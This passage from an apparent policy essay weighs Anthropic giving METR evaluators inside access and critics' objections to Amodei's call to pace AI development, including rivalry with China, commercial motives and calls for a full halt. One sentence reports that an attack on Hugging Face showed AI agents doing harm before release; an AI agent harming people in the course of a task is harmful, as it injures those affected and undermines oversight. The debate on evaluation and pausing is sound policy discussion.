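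Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

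The arrangement addresses a weakness that Amodei admitted in his first essay. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's November study shows the value and limits of inside access, since it drew on internal data but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

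Six people may also be too few. The security consultant Jacob Krell notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week.

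Evaluators make a slowdown easier to trust, though they don't cause one by themselves. A rival or a government could learn from them whether a company had really paused. METR's staff, for example, may be able to check the date of Anthropic's pretraining run, which the company's critics can't do. Altman promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, and the voluntary White House accord of September recommended similar steps.

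### The objection that others will win

President Trump rejected the call to slow down within days. Alberto quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". In the terms of Carlsmith's example, this amounts to putting almost no value on a world led by the rival, and a government that believes this has good reason to race. But the belief could be mistaken, and it leaves out the possibility that nobody wins. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to threaten the American lead. A six-week delay would also use only a small part of the lead that Amodei expected from chip controls.

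In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called American chip controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so he isn't a neutral judge, but if he is right, Amodei's plan to widen the lead first through chip controls could shrink it instead.

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, also quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, since he openly wants to widen the American lead before negotiating. He may still be sincere about safety, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits that take effect once it has fallen further behind.

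Others suspect a commercial motive. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. Anthropic had just gone public when Amodei called for a new law, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. But Amodei's proposals would also expose Anthropic to lawsuits, stricter state laws and a regulator able to ban its models.

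Elon Musk supported the first essay but doubted that research would slow down. According to Outlook India, he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This roughly describes 2026, when Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do harm before they are released.

It is also hard to define what companies should slow down. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pace" to "pause". The New Indian Express notes that SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could help tell the two apart, but China would have to accept them too.

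### The objection that pacing is too little

Mowshowitz doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough, and complains that Amodei gives little argument for saying they will. If Mowshowitz is right, a race to copy Anthropic's standards does not make up for how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals by competing with them.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, but after Part 2 he thought 85 was more accurate. He thinks the driver should stop. The comparison is persuasive if there is a cliff and nobody can see it coming, but less so if researchers can improve their view while the car is moving. Interpretability is meant to do this, though the record so far suggests that it is progressing slowly.

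Some people wanted companies to stop even without an agreement. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argued in August that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading company, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree yet but was much less sure than two weeks before. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause and reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that each had once promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

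A halt would be easier to monitor than a speed limit, because it is easier to count chips than to measure rates of self-improvement. Governments could limit the size of training runs and track the specialized chips that large runs require. Carlsmith agrees that the small number of chip suppliers gives governments leverage, but he objects that the strictest proposals leave too little room for the alignment research that a pause is supposed to allow.

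A halt could exempt that research, and Amodei's own argument suggests there would be plenty to do. If current models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could study them for years without building better ones. But they would still have to show that their findings applied to more capable models, which they couldn't test until someone trained one.
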